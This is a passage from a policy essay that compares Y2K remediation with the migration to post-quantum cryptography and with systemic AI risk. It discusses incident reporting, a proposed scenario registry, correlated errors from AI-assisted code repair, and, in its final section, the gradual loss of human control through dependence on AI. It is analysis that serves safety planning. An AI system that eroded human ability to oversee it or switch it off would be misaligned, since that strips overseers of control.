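| US government | Digital signatures in the same systems | End of 2031 | Federal Register |
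| G7 countries | The change to post-quantum methods | 2034 | TechRadar |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The change to post-quantum methods | 2035 | TechRadar |

These dates may move. NIST (2026) wants to reconsider how long the old methods will remain adequate, and Johnson reports that NIST plans to retire them sooner. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies supported a faster change, but asked only that it happen "as soon as possible".

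The deadline may already have passed for some data because, according to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted information to read later. Suppose a hospital sends a record in 2026 that must stay secret for 20 years, and an adversary copies it. The hospital replaces its cryptography in 2030, five years before the adversary learns to break the old method. The adversary can still read the copied record in 2035, 11 years before its secrecy was due to end. Y2K repairs did not have this problem, since a payroll program repaired in December 1999 worked as well in January 2000 as one repaired in 1996.

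Y2K field expansion will work until the year 9999, but the post-quantum standards replacing older cryptography may not last. In November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some of these standards, though the attack is far beyond any existing computer. *AI Raises Specter of a Cryptographic Y2K* (Daly, 2026) reports that an outside review group advised everyone to keep switching, because the old methods would be much easier for a quantum computer to break. NIST remains confident in its standards, though the head of its post-quantum work told Johnson that every round of evaluation had eliminated at least one candidate.

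*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats the ability to change encryption methods as the real measure of readiness. In July, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, since the world is still choosing its new encryption methods.

Few companies appear to have got far. Gartner analyst Mark Horvath told Daly that only about 15% of the companies working with Gartner were taking the threat seriously, had set aside money and had begun to switch. The share among all companies may well be lower, since those that pay for technology advice are probably better prepared than most.

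Like Koskinen, officials also have to encourage work without causing panic. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. Koskinen could reassure people by publishing details, but in December 2026 details might have helped attackers. Johnson describes a week of intense rumours among cryptographers and industry leaders.

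### Institutions that AI could borrow

An inventory would be just as useful for AI. A hospital that buys AI services from three companies needs to know whether all three use the same model, and whether its backup runs in the same data centre as they do. If suppliers listed this in a machine-readable form, the hospital could find every product that uses a faulty model within minutes. The list would need frequent updates, because a provider can change the model without renaming the product.

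Companies would also need to report faults to one another, and the 1998 disclosure act offers one way to protect them when they do. In the IY2KCC's experience, test results for particular medical devices helped owners, but confidential information about whole organisations, such as airports, was usually no better than what was already public. This suggests that an AI incident report should name the model, the version and the conditions of the failure, since a general grade for the company would be less useful.

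Some companies and governments have promised to share such warnings. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories agreed to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The IY2KCC, by contrast, received status reports from 159 countries.

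*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that in September 2026 the US government announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents. This is more like the secure telephone line to Moscow during the rollover than like the IY2KCC. It might keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but a hospital could not use it to find out which AI service had failed. The channel may also never open, as happened with the permanent missile-warning centre that the United States and Russia agreed to build.

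Joint tests could carry over well to AI because the participants don't need to know what will cause a failure. A group of banks could all stop using the same AI provider one Saturday and see whether the other providers could handle the extra work. Testing one model would not reveal this kind of congestion, just as testing one radio did not reveal it in the power companies' drills.

A temporary coordinator like Koskinen is best suited to a job that ends, such as moving essential services off a cryptographic method that is no longer safe. Nobody could say when to close an office responsible for AI failures in general. The rollover watch was also temporary. Governments could keep it fully staffed for about ten days because they knew which days mattered, but AI would need a smaller, permanent watch. That watch would probably still notice outages sooner than wrong answers, since the one in January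 2000 missed hundreds of thousands of duplicate card charges.

Mengesha's main complaint is that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and have little to offer on how companies and governments would respond together. The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority:

1. An independent panel writes a set of possible emergencies.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies each file a plan that states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
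3. The authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and conflicts, and suggests changes.
4. The panel revises the emergencies after drills and real incidents.

Suppose a hospital plans to switch to provider B if provider A fails. Provider B plans to refuse new customers when demand rises by 30%. Each plan is sensible by itself, but together they leave the hospital with no service. Someone would have to read both plans to notice the problem before the emergency.

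Y2K contingency plans could clash in the same way, as the power industry found when large customers considered shutting down during the rollover. But the registry is only a proposal, and companies might fill it with promises as vague as the letters Cambridge received from its suppliers. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts or access to public computing resources, and requiring companies to put up money they would lose if they broke their promises.

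### Cheaper repairs from a shared tool

AI could also make large repairs much cheaper. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript software, from one programming language to another. Anthropic's Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with Sumner as the only engineer supervising it. According to Willison, the new version appears to be running on millions of devices.

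At that speed, about 16,000 engineers could have rewritten all 180 billion lines of COBOL in Rao's estimate within a year. Rao thought Y2K would need at least 200,000 extra programmers for about three years. The comparison overstates how much AI would have helped, because Sumner had created Bun and had all its source code. Many Y2K owners had lost their code or no longer understood it, and they spent more time on testing than on repairs. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But even if ordinary repairs end up costing ten times as much as this example suggests, owners could afford to fix many old systems that they now leave alone.

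The companies that issued the August warning similarly wrote that AI is already giving defenders "new ways to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years", in a letter quoted by Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Many of the signatories sell AI or security services, but Sumner's result gives the claim some support.

Relying on one model for repairs creates a new shared dependency. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that when Gergely met Sumner, the model Sumner had used for the rewrite was unavailable because of US government export controls. A company halfway through an urgent repair could have lost its main tool overnight for a reason unrelated to its software.

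The model could also make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose 1,000 companies use it to repair similar payroll programs, and it misapplies an unusual overtime rule. Perhaps 20 companies would have ended up with that mistake if each had used its own programmers, but with a single model, most of them might. If they also use the same model to check the repairs, it will probably miss the mistake. A different model would be a better checker, and a person who knows the payroll rules would be better still.

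### AI fears as another Y2K

Some commentators use Y2K as a reason to dismiss warnings about AI. In September, Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, suggested that people had planned the latest AI panic and staged the incidents behind it, though Strom conceded there was "no direct proof". In November, Smith (2026), in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, made the same comparison but summarised the argument more mildly, saying the nation needs to modernise "but safely".

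The usual argument is that experts predicted a disaster in 2000, nothing much happened, and so the new warnings are probably exaggerated too. This is partly right, since forecasts of national blackouts were wrong and Quiggin had good grounds for thinking that many small organisations could have waited. More recently, before Anthropic published its research in November 2026, people feared that AI had broken the encryption in everyday use, but Johnson reports that the research turned out to have no effect on it.

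But Y2K faults were real, and some did serious harm, including to the women who received wrong test results from PathLAN. US security agencies, and not only companies with something to sell, also issued the December warning about cryptography. Strom wrote before that warning. The warning doesn't show whether the earlier incidents were genuine, but it does show that at least one alarming claim about AI had some basis.

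The quiet rollover in 2000 is very weak evidence about how often AI systems will fail. It can show that people who warn about computers sometimes exaggerate, but researchers have to measure directly how many companies depend on one model and how often different models make the same mistake.

The success of the Y2K effort is weak evidence that a similar campaign would make AI safe. The International Y2K Cooperation Center concluded from that success that "technology can be managed", but nobody has shown that the repairs prevented a national collapse, and the organisers had a fixed date, a known fault and a test for it. Companies preparing for AI outages can partly make up for the lack of these advantages with backups and drills. They have much less to work with against wrong answers shared by many AI systems, even if a campaign attracts plenty of money and goodwill.

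### Dependence without a fault to repair

A repair campaign with a deadline does not address the slow loss of human control through dependence on AI, which Gruetzemacher includes among the accidental ways of losing control. People might rely on AI for so long that they lose essential skills, lose control of infrastructure, or can no longer agree to switch the systems off.

Suppose a tax office lets an AI system decide simple appeals, then difficult ones, and stops training staff to decide them. After 15 years, nobody there can do the work. The system may never have had a fault, so an inventory would list it as working and it would pass every test. The office never had a day when it should have repaired something, because each step saved money and seemed reasonable at the time.

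Many Y2K contingency plans assumed that people could still do the work themselves, as workers at a power station in Kazakhstan did after the rollover. A circuit breaker that shuts off an AI system also depends on this ability, since officials will hesitate to use it if nobody can do the work without the system. The tax office could maintain this ability by having staff decide some appeals without AI every month, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as it used the system.
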